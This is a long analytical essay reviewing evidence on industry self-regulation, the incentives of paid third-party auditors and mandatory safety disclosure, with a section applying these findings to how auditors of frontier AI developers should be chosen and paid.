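A code against pollution might increase it if membership acts as a substitute for cleaning up. A firm under pressure from neighbours and campaigners can point to the code, and once the pressure eases it has less reason to spend money on scrubbers. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found some support for this, since the code's effect was worse at plants that had been relatively clean. The dirtiest plants may have learned from other members or felt more pressure from them.

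### Members' accidents

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a much more favourable result for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and the 304 accidents there that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants.

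To correct for selection, the researchers used the share of a firm's toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants. The law already required firms to control these pollutants, so a firm with a high share gave up less by joining. They argue that this share does not directly affect accidents, because the equipment that burns or absorbs pollutants is separate from the guards and pressure controls that protect workers.

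With this correction, the code prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a fall of 69%. The estimated reduction was 5.75 per 100, or 86%, for accidents that involved leaks, high pressure, fires, explosions or breaches of safety rules related to the code.

Those two numbers can't both be right. The 212 accidents in the narrower group are all included in the 304, yet the model estimates that the code prevented almost twice as many accidents in that group as in total. Without the code, by the same estimates, members would have had 6.70 accidents per 100 plants in the narrower group but only 4.31 in total. Both reductions were statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the reduction in fatal accidents wasn't significant.

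When the researchers used matching instead, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Members' actual rate was 1.59, so that would be a fall of roughly 30%, from about 2.25. This estimate is easier to believe, although hidden differences between the firms could still distort it. The code probably reduced accidents in these years, but by much less than 69%.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast with pollution by the costs and benefits of each goal to a firm. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, stops production and raises its insurance and liability costs. A firm could go on emitting some of the chemicals in the Toxics Release Inventory at little cost because they were unregulated. Cutting pollution often means rebuilding part of a plant, whereas managers can prevent some accidents by being attentive, correcting known faults and giving workers time to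 follow procedures. Workers also have a strong interest in not getting hurt.

If this is right, requiring the chief executive's signature may have been the most useful part of the code. A chief executive who must sign a safety report each year, and then meet other chief executives, has a reason to ask what is in it. That can be enough to make a firm act on the report when it would gain from doing so, but probably not when it would lose money and nobody outside can see whether it acted.

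The benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar model to 1995–2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. They suggest that the code mainly helped its early adopters, or that the rest of the industry caught up. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the code's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so many non-members had to do much the same things.

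### Adding an outside auditor

In 1996 the association introduced its first checks, voluntary peer reviews in which people from within the industry examined a company's management systems but not its emissions or compliance with the law. Li and colleagues describe two surveys that tested whether members kept the code's promise to be open with the public. In 1992 the campaign group PIRG phoned 192 participating facilities with nine questions about their policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. When PIRG repeated the survey in 1998, two years after peer review began, only 25% of facilities were willing and able to share the information the programme required.

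King and Lenox had concluded that a code needs "informed outsiders" who can investigate firms and impose penalties. They pointed to the nuclear industry's code, which had a government regulator behind it. In 2002 the chemical association decided to require third-party certification from 2005, and gave every member until the end of 2007 to complete its first audits. Accredited auditors visit the company's headquarters and some of its plants, and a company can choose a version that also certifies it to ISO 14001 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

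The certification requirement offers a nearly ideal test of what an auditor adds, because the code already existed, the members were already in it, and the requirement applied to all of them at about the same time. The final version of *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) applied difference-in-differences to data from 1996 to 2010 on 821 chemical plants, some owned by members and some not. It found no statistically discernible average effect of certification on emissions, and the result held under several assumptions about selection.

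In the 2013 draft, members' average emissions fell by 58,000 pounds more than non-members' after 2005, but the percentage declines did not differ significantly. Both can be true because members polluted more to begin with. For example, a 20% cut removes 40,000 pounds at a plant that emits 200,000, but only 10,000 at a plant that emits 50,000. Comparing only pounds could therefore lead someone to credit the auditors with a difference that came from members' higher starting emissions.

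Certification doesn't seem to have prevented accidents either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. This is weaker evidence than the emissions result, because the study's 10,315 yearly observations would include only about 130 accidents at the 1988–2001 rate. A reduction of a fifth would therefore be very hard to detect.

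The pollution study could also have missed a benefit in two ways. First, companies knew from 2002 that auditors were coming, so some may have improved while preparing, before the study's starting point of 2005. Dyreborg and colleagues' results left the same possibility open for Danish workplaces. Second, the 2013 draft left out plants that moved into or out of the programme. If the prospect of an audit drove some of the worst polluters to leave, certification would have made membership a better guide to a firm's behaviour, but the comparison would not have shown this.

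A more basic explanation is that auditors checked whether a company had a pollution target and a system for pursuing it, but the company chose the target, which could be too weak to reduce emissions. An audit can stop a firm from claiming to have a system it doesn't have, but it can't do much about a firm that honestly meets an easy target.

The American Chemistry Council still requires its members to undergo third-party audits, according to its *Measuring Our Progress to Enhance Our Performance*. Since 2024, members have also had to report more data on their results, including their air emissions.

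## When do paid auditors report the truth?

Auditors can only improve safety if they report what they find. But the firm that pays for an audit usually also decides whether to hire the auditor again, so an auditor who reports a serious fault risks losing the client.

### What a false pass is worth

Suppose an auditor finds a fault that should cost a client its certificate, and considers passing the client anyway. Let q be the chance that an honest report loses the client, R the value of that client's future business, p the chance that someone catches a false report, and L what the auditor then loses in fines, lawsuits and other clients. A false pass pays when

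q × R > p × L.

Suppose an honest report has an even chance of losing the auditor a client worth $1 million, so honesty costs $500,000 on average, and getting caught giving a false pass would cost $5 million. The auditor then saves money by being honest only if the chance of getting caught is above 10%. At 5%, a false pass costs $250,000 on average, which is less than the cost of honesty. At 15%, it costs $750,000.

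Harsher penalties can't easily make up for a lack of checking. If only one false report in 100 is detected, L has to exceed $50 million before honest reporting is more profitable than false reporting, and a small audit firm doesn't have that much to lose.

An auditor may also save money by skipping the work. If a thorough audit costs $300,000 more than a superficial one, a false pass in this example is worth $800,000 to the auditor, and honest reporting is no longer more profitable even when the chance of detection is 15%.

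How easily a false report can be caught depends on what the auditor examines. A regulator can check a report on a chimney's smoke by measuring the smoke again. An auditor's opinion of how well an AI developer would respond to the theft of a model is much harder to check, and a weak plan may go unnoticed until a theft happens.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their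 certification for inaccurate reports.

Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

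The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment, starting in 2009, on the 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that they judged subject to these audits. A lottery put about half of the plants into a new system, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
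- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

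Near the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares what the auditors reported with what the re-checks found. "Just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the legal maximum.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
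| The same, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that auditors falsely put within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors seem to have invented many readings, choosing numbers that were legal but not suspiciously low. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

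Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants it had been assigned than at plants that had hired it. So the improvement can't have come only from more honest firms joining the new system.

Plants in the new system then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimated reduction also depends heavily on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, although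 the researchers had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the reductions came from the very worst polluters. The regulator was much tougher on these plants, which probably explains the pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered the plant's power cut off in over 70% of cases. For pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Honest reports made plants cleaner where the regulator was likely to act on them, but other plants had little reason to respond.

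### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers tested the reforms as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show what random assignment or the central pool would have achieved alone.

The evidence on two other parts of the new system is weaker. Accuracy bonuses began only in the second year. The pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system, which had fallen through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more accurate, provided that nothing else changed at the same time. Re-checks may also have had a separate effect. When the researchers re-checked plants under the old system, auditors whose work had just been re-checked reported more accurately at those plants.

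Duflo and colleagues could rule out the explanation that richer audit firms are more honest. Firms working under both systems reported differently under each, even though the extra income made the whole firm richer. Higher fees might still have helped by giving auditors more to lose.

In the formula, assignment lowers q, re-checks raise p, and bonuses raise L. The researchers expect these measures to depend on one another. A plant can bribe an assigned auditor if nobody re-checks the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, re-checks have to outweigh the business an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency.

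Gujarat adopted only part of the package. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that supported the study, reports that the state began assigning auditors at random and fixing their fees in January 2015. By 2019 it had not introduced on-site re-checks. The experiment did not test this partial version, which may work much less well. Cost was probably not a good reason to adopt only part of the package, since the researchers tentatively estimated that the full package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

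### Auditors in supply chains

Clothing brands and other large buyers send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. According to a 2021 video summary of the study, auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when members of the audit team had visited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when it was all male.

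The result on payment fits the formula, since a buyer has less reason than a supplier to drop an auditor who finds violations. The result on training suggests that badly trained auditors may miss violations. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that the auditor knows the truth and decides whether to report it.

These comparisons use the auditors' own counts, which nobody re-checked as in Gujarat, so a higher count might not always be more accurate. Returning auditors may find fewer violations because the factory fixed the ones they found last time. But Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* summarises a review by Short and Toffel which found that monitors are more lenient with long-standing clients, and with clients to whom they could sell other services. In the formula, R then includes the consultancy the auditor hopes to sell, which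 can be worth far more than the audit.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) also found in *Code Contingencies* that suppliers improved more when the auditors were highly trained and when the buyer's programme took a cooperative approach, and improved most when both were true. An auditor can apparently be financially independent of a supplier without being adversarial.

### Three failures that auditors had certified

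The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to sell the implants across Europe. According to a 2017 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, all announced, and never examined its business records or had an implant tested. The patient who brought the case argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

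The court held that certifiers had no general duty under European law at the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on signs that something was wrong. In 2021 a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. Negligent or not, an auditor who did only the routine checks could have passed PIP without lying.

Auditors of the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi had a better chance of seeing the danger. The Italian certifier RINA left the audit to a local subcontractor, and in August 2012 it certified the factory to SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. About three weeks later, a fire killed more than 250 people there. A Pakistani court ruled in 2020 that arsonists had started it, but arson doesn't explain why so many workers were trapped. Investigators found locked exits and barred windows.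 A manager could have unlocked the exits for the audit, but the window bars would have been harder to hide.

Auditors apparently knew about the danger at Brumadinho in Brazil, where a dam holding mining waste collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. The German certifier TÜV SÜD had declared the dam stable in 2018. State prosecutors allege that its engineers had calculated a safety factor (the dam's strength divided by the load on it) of 1.09, when the usual minimum was 1.3. They also allege that another firm had refused to vouch for the dam and lost the work, and that TÜV SÜD wanted to keep its consultancy contracts with the dam's owner, the mining company Vale. TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. If the prosecutors are right, the auditors had good reason to think that q was close to 1.

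These cases can't be used to estimate how often certificates fail, because courts and inquiries rarely examine certified sites where nothing went wrong. They suggest that better incentives would not prevent every failure. Better incentives might have changed the decision at Brumadinho, but exposing PIP would have required someone to test an implant or read the invoices.

### Who should choose and pay an AI developer's auditor?

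The simplest arrangement is for AI developers to hire their own auditors. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for a rival scheme, reports in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that OpenAI favours this, with CAISI (the US government's AI standards centre) setting the audit method.

The accord that several of the largest AI companies reached with the White House in September 2026 also calls for outside auditors or evaluators. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from stricter rules, but her criticism is fair.

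Letting developers choose their own auditors is quick, and an auditor with a good reputation has a lot to lose from a scandal. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a specialist auditor that earned equal fees from four of them would lose a quarter of that income if it upset one. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can matter more in markets with few auditors, but they think recent American history shows that reputation isn't enough without a regulator.

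To reduce the pressure, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers, wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies, and work on standard terms that make it harder to shop around for a lenient auditor. A new body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much like the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002. This oversight would raise both p and L. Developers would still pay their auditors, though, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other payment models.

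A government could instead assign auditors, as Gujarat does, and charge developers a fixed fee. Developers would then have no way to reward leniency with repeat business. But the Gujarat system relied on interchangeable auditors whose work was easy to repeat. There were 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and checking their work meant measuring the same pollutant again at the same chimney or drain. Few organisations can assess a frontier developer, and two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether its safeguards are good enough.

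A newly assigned auditor would also need time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this learning is expensive, but the supply-chain studies suggest that auditors may become more lenient as they get to know a client. Re-checks would also help with this leniency, and some AI audit work can be repeated. A second team could re-run a random sample of the tests on a model, or read a random sample of the company's incident records and compare its conclusions with the auditor's.

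Fathom supports a rival scheme, a licensed market of independent verification organisations. In one of two influential versions of the idea, which Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets", developers must buy oversight from private regulators, which the government licenses and holds accountable for meeting safety standards.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. Developers that opt in and earn a certificate would be protected from tort lawsuits (claims for compensation) when customers misuse their models. Ball, who was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote it, argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly to a technology whose models change almost weekly. He proposes that several private bodies compete and try different methods. They would certify whole companies, because a rule written for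 today's models can soon be out of date.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed verifiers, and Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five such verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes these measures and a similar California bill, SB 813.

The essay's main objection is that developers would typically still choose and pay the verifier. Competition among verifiers could make this worse, because a developer that dislikes one verdict can take its business elsewhere. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and a government that can withdraw a licence can make L very large. But even a large L won't deter verifiers from issuing lax certificates if these are rarely discovered.

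The protection from lawsuits also discourages honest reporting, because it makes a certificate more valuable to the developer and removes some of the court cases that could have exposed a bad one. A government could keep the licensed market and remove much of the conflict of interest by assigning each developer a licensed verifier.

The essay instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.5% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $1 billion, and a careless one has a 2% chance. The expected costs are $5 million and $20 million a year. An insurer that mistakes the careless developer for the careful one, and sets its price accordingly, loses $15 million a year on average, even if nobody discovers the mistake.

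Insurers might also invest in safety themselves. A post from the Institute for Law & AI compares them with a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood. Each homeowner ignores the protection that a fire-resistant house gives the neighbours, but the insurer saves money on all the houses. An insurer covering several AI developers could have a similar reason to pay for safety research that the developers all use.

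However, insurers may not want the business. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* notes that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the industry's reluctance largely to missing information. Insurers can't see which models their customers run, or whether their customers' claimed safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' security.

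This seems easier to overcome for a few frontier developers than for the thousands of businesses that use their models, because an insurer could demand access to the company before selling it a policy. The insurer would probably need auditors to use that access. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) predicts that independent verification will come first and make insurance possible. But the insurer would choose and pay the auditor. This would put it in a similar position to the clothing brands, whose auditors reported more violations than auditors paid by suppliers, and it would want to know about any problems before setting the price.

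Insurance works less well for the largest disasters. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer loses no more from an accident that costs $100 billion than from one that costs $1 billion. The insurer therefore has good reason to prevent accidents that lead to ordinary claims, but too little reason to spend money preventing a catastrophe. A government would still have to check developers' precautions against catastrophes itself or pay someone to do it.

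## Does having to publish safety results improve them?

An auditor's findings usually go to the firm, its customers or a regulator. A disclosure law makes safety information public, in the hope that someone will use it to penalize careless firms.

*Full Disclosure* (2007) sets out the best-known theory of when public disclosure works. Fung, Graham and Weil argue in it that people must get usable information when they are making a decision, and that firms must then notice and respond to the change in people's choices. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window is more useful to diners choosing where to eat than an inspection report in a government office.

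Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure usually fails. People receive far more disclosures than they could read, can't interpret many of them, and often have better uses for their time. Lawmakers keep requiring them because disclosure seems cheap and has few opponents. The book is mainly about documents, such as loan terms and medical consent forms, that are meant to help consumers and patients make difficult decisions.

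Safety disclosure often has a different audience, and the strongest studies of it found sizeable improvements. Most of these studies measured violations of safety rules rather than injuries. A violation such as a missing machine guard is closer to an outcome than a written safety policy is, but it doesn't mean anyone has been hurt.

### Records that were already public

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. In response, Senator Jay Rockefeller added a mine-safety provision to the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. The provision required companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to list serious safety violations, proposed penalties and deaths at their mines in their quarterly and annual financial reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, American companies also had to file a separate notice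 within four business days.

This information was already public, because the Mine Safety and Health Administration had posted inspection results on its website since 2000, usually within 24 hours. But few people visited the site, and it often listed a mine under the name of a subsidiary, so an investor would have struggled to work out the parent company's record. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) could therefore measure what happened when information that was already public became more prominent.

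A difference-in-differences analysis of data from 2002 to 2013 compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners weren't registered. After the disclosure rule took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries fell by 13% at the mines with registered owners, relative to the others. The injury figure includes only injuries that killed or permanently disabled a worker or kept one off work for at least a week. These mines averaged about 1.45 such injuries per 100 full-time workers a year, so a mine with 500 workers would have had roughly one fewer each year.

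The injury result is particularly useful because the financial reports did not have to include non-fatal injuries, so a company could not make its published record look better by hiding them.

Citations are easier to distort, since inspectors may hesitate to write up a serious violation when they know investors will read about it. But minor citations, which the reports left out, also fell. They should have risen if inspectors had been downgrading serious violations to minor ones.

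A harder problem is that the rule followed a disaster, so public anger might have pushed listed companies to improve more than private ones even without the rule on financial reports. Christensen and colleagues checked this by looking at 2006, when another mining disaster led to a new safety law that covered all mines equally. Mines owned by listed and private companies responded alike that time, which makes the explanation less likely, although companies might have reacted differently to the later disaster. The researchers also found no sign that listed companies were selling more of their most dangerous mines to private owners.

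As safety improved, coal output per hour of work fell by 7.1% at the affected mines relative to the others. The researchers estimate that this raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

Investors may have provided the pressure. When a company filed a notice of imminent danger, its shares fell by an average of 0.41% relative to the market over two days. For companies that filed several notices, the fall after the first was about 2%. Before the rule, share prices hardly moved when the government posted an imminent danger order on its website. Mutual funds also cut their holdings in quarters when a company filed a notice, especially funds with a stated policy of socially responsible investment.

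Most of the share-price results are statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and three-quarters of the companies never filed a notice. Christensen and colleagues mention that disclosure might also improve safety because senior managers must certify financial reports and so have to look at their safety record every quarter. The chief executive's signature may have helped Responsible Care reduce accidents in the same way.

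The United States had only five mining disasters between 2000 and 2014, too few for the study to show whether the rule made another disaster like Upper Big Branch less likely.

### Customers who cannot switch

Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to produce a yearly report for their customers that lists any violations of drinking water standards. The duty to distribute it depends on how many people a supplier serves:

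| People served | How customers get the report |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 | On request |
| 501 to 9,999 | Through publication, for instance in a local newspaper |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | By mail |
| 100,000 or more | By mail and online |

Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the disclosure rule cut total violations by 30% to 44% at the larger suppliers, which had to mail their reports to customers. According to the Transparency Policy Project, they estimated a 40% to 57% reduction in severe health violations.

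A single state has too few suppliers to separate the effect of mailing from that of newspaper publication. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) therefore used data on 46,900 suppliers across the country from 1990 to 2001. It counted only health violations, in which the water contained too much of a contaminant or the supplier failed to treat it properly. It matched suppliers just above each size threshold, as well as larger ones, with similar suppliers below it, and compared how their violations changed after 1998.

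Disclosure cut violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted for at least four years. Violations were rare to begin with, so this amounts to about one fewer violation a year for every 24 suppliers. Newspaper publication accounted for most of the effect. Mailing and online posting may have reduced violations further, but the estimates of their effects varied with the statistical model.

On raw averages, yearly violations fell by 0.023 per supplier above the 500-person threshold and rose by 0.016 per supplier in the matched group below it. About two-fifths of the 0.039 gap therefore comes from the increase at smaller suppliers. That part counts as a benefit of disclosure only if violations would also have risen at the larger suppliers without the rule. Tests found that the two groups followed similar trends before the rule, which supports that assumption.

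Reducing one danger can also increase another, but Baker and colleagues found no sign that violations for disinfection by-products rose as those for microbes fell. The risk was that a supplier anxious about publishing a bacteria violation would add more disinfectant, which kills microbes but reacts with other substances in the water to form by-products, some of which may cause cancer.

The records are less reliable. Government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the national database. Missing records would mostly make the result less precise, but they would bias it if under-reporting changed differently at large and small suppliers. The database also contains no measurements from periods without a violation, so the researchers couldn't check whether suppliers had timed and located their sampling to avoid finding violations.

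It isn't obvious why a water supplier would care about the report. Suppliers are local monopolies, about half are publicly owned, and most of the private ones don't aim to make a profit. Their customers can buy bottled water, but Baker and colleagues estimate that drinking accounts for only about 3% of household water use. Residents could complain to politicians, but then one might expect a larger effect where residents are richer, better educated or more environmentally minded, and the effect did not differ by income, education or voting.

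Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that suppliers learned from measuring and reporting their performance and then improved their processes, but they had no data on those processes to test this. Such learning also can't easily explain the difference at the 500-person threshold, because the smallest suppliers had to prepare a report too, and all suppliers had been reporting violations to the government for years. Perhaps managers paid more attention to a violation when they expected it to appear in the local newspaper, even if few of their neighbours would have read about it.

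### Publicising the worst offenders

Mining companies and water suppliers had to publish their records, good or bad, but OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, publicised only the worst. From May 2009, its regional offices were supposed to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Only about 1% of inspections led to fines that large. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications, and the head of OSHA called the approach "regulation by shaming".

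OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so a firm had no reason to bargain its fine down to $39,000. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, could therefore use regression discontinuity, as Li and Singleton did for inspections. He looked at later inspections of other workplaces nearby in the same sector, where managers and workers were most likely to have seen the news. He compared workplaces near one fined just above the cutoff with workplaces near one fined just below it.

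OSHA's offices did not follow the rule strictly. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 24 percentage points. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at similar workplaces within 5 kilometres. The effect of one press release is then

0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection.

Inspectors normally found 2.3 violations, so this is a fall of 73%. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, and the upper end is impossible because it exceeds 2.3. Within 50 kilometres, violations fell by 0.66 per inspection, or about 30%. This estimate uses far more inspections and is easier to believe.

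According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), one OSHA press release deters as many violations as 210 inspections. The number is high because each press release reaches many workplaces. In Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, Johnson refers to about 311 later inspections of firms in the same industry within 31 miles (50 kilometres). If each found 0.66 fewer violations, the total would fall by about 205. An ordinary inspection is estimated to cut later violations at the same workplace by 48%, or roughly one violation, so OSHA would need about 200 inspections to match one press release. Johnson's 2017 draft put the figure at 40 or more, so the estimate depends on the assumptions used.

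The effect on the publicised firms themselves is less certain. Firms fined just above the cutoff had 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections than those fined just below it. When Johnson left out inspections that followed a complaint, referral or accident, the difference shrank to 0.64 and could easily have been due to chance. The smaller sample is the fairer test because a press release can change which firms have accidents or attract complaints, and so which firms OSHA inspects.

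Workers seem to have been the main users of the information. In counties where unions were relatively common, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection at similar workplaces within 10 kilometres, while the estimated effect was almost zero where unions were less common. Johnson found the same pattern when he compared states that limit unions' power through "right-to-work" laws with states that don't. He argues that workers who read about a dangerous factory nearby can demand improvements at their own, but employers give way only if refusing would be costly.

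Managers might instead have learned from the press releases what OSHA's inspectors were looking for. When the nearby fine crossed the cutoff, violations of the rules that the publicised firm had broken fell by 0.22 per inspection, and violations of all other rules fell by the same amount. The first drop was larger in percentage terms, so managers may have learned something from the press releases, but they did not fix only the faults they had read about.

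Johnson also found fewer injuries at other workplaces, which he measured by counting the inspections OSHA opened after a death or another very serious accident. This measure avoids much of the under-reporting that affects minor injuries. But such accidents are rare, and when he split them by the strength of local unions, the estimates were too imprecise to show which areas had benefited.

### Pollution figures from the polluters

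The Toxics Release Inventory is the most famous disclosure scheme and one of the hardest to evaluate. Congress created it in 1986, two years after the Bhopal disaster, and the studies of Responsible Care and pollution rely on its data. The government publishes the figures for every plant. Reported releases fell a long way after the inventory was created, including by nearly half at the chemical plants that King and Lenox studied.

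Share prices provide some evidence that publicity contributed. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that listed companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the government first published the figures. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

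This suggests that investors disliked the news and managers responded, but an unexpectedly high figure could also have attracted lawsuits and regulators that might have forced the same cuts without pressure from investors. As with Responsible Care, the dirtiest plants may also have had the cheapest cuts to make.

The overall fall is even harder to attribute to disclosure. The register has no figures from before companies had to report, and none for similar plants that were exempt. Clean Air Act rules were also forcing cuts in the same years.

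Some of the reported fall may not have happened. Plants can estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a plant that changes its method can report a lower figure while releasing the same amount. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the register with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported declines did not always match what the monitors recorded.

A newer study of fracking avoids several of these problems. Fracking extracts gas and oil by pumping fluid into rock at high pressure, and brings up large amounts of salty, toxic wastewater. From around 2010, many American states required drilling companies to disclose the location of each new well, its operator and the chemicals in the fluid. The companies did not have to disclose spills or water pollution, so this was not outcome disclosure.

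Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, measured the outcome separately, using 325,351 measurements of rivers and other surface water from 2006 to 2019 to look for four salts common in fracking wastewater. These measurements began before the rules and did not come from the drilling companies, so they can show a change that the companies could not have made up. States introduced their rules at different times, which let the researchers compare areas with fracking to nearby areas without it as each rule took effect.

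Salt concentrations fell by 9% to 14% after disclosure became mandatory, although the result for one of the four salts, bromide, was generally not statistically significant. Water usually becomes saltier about three to six months after drilling begins, when a new well produces a lot of wastewater. That temporary rise shrank by 22%. Spills and leaks also became less likely, which suggests companies were handling their wastewater more carefully. The number of new wells fell only slightly, and production from those drilled did not change.

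A general economic slowdown or a broader clean-up seems unlikely to explain much of the improvement. Measures of water quality unrelated to fracking did not improve in the same way, and neither did salt levels in areas with only conventional drilling, which the rules didn't cover. Adjusting for other state rules on fracking made no real difference.

Local campaigners apparently used the information. After the rules took effect, newspapers wrote more about fracking's environmental effects, more people volunteered for anti-fracking groups, and protests became more common. Water quality improved most in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group. It also improved more where listed companies owned a larger share of the wells, possibly because they face more scrutiny than private companies.

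Usually nobody could tell which company had polluted a river, because several often drilled in the same area. This could have led to free riding, as with Responsible Care. The rules may have prevented it by showing who was drilling where, so that campaigners could put pressure on individual companies even without proof of who was responsible.

### Who has to read it?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection fits the water reports best, because those were the only disclosures here aimed mainly at ordinary households. Sending a report to every home didn't reliably work better than printing it in a newspaper. Violations still fell, so whether customers read the reports may have mattered less than what managers expected them to notice.

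The other schemes didn't need many readers. A fund manager can sell shares after reading one notice, and a union representative can raise a press release at the next meeting with management. They also have practice reading such information, unlike most householders who are given a table of contaminants.

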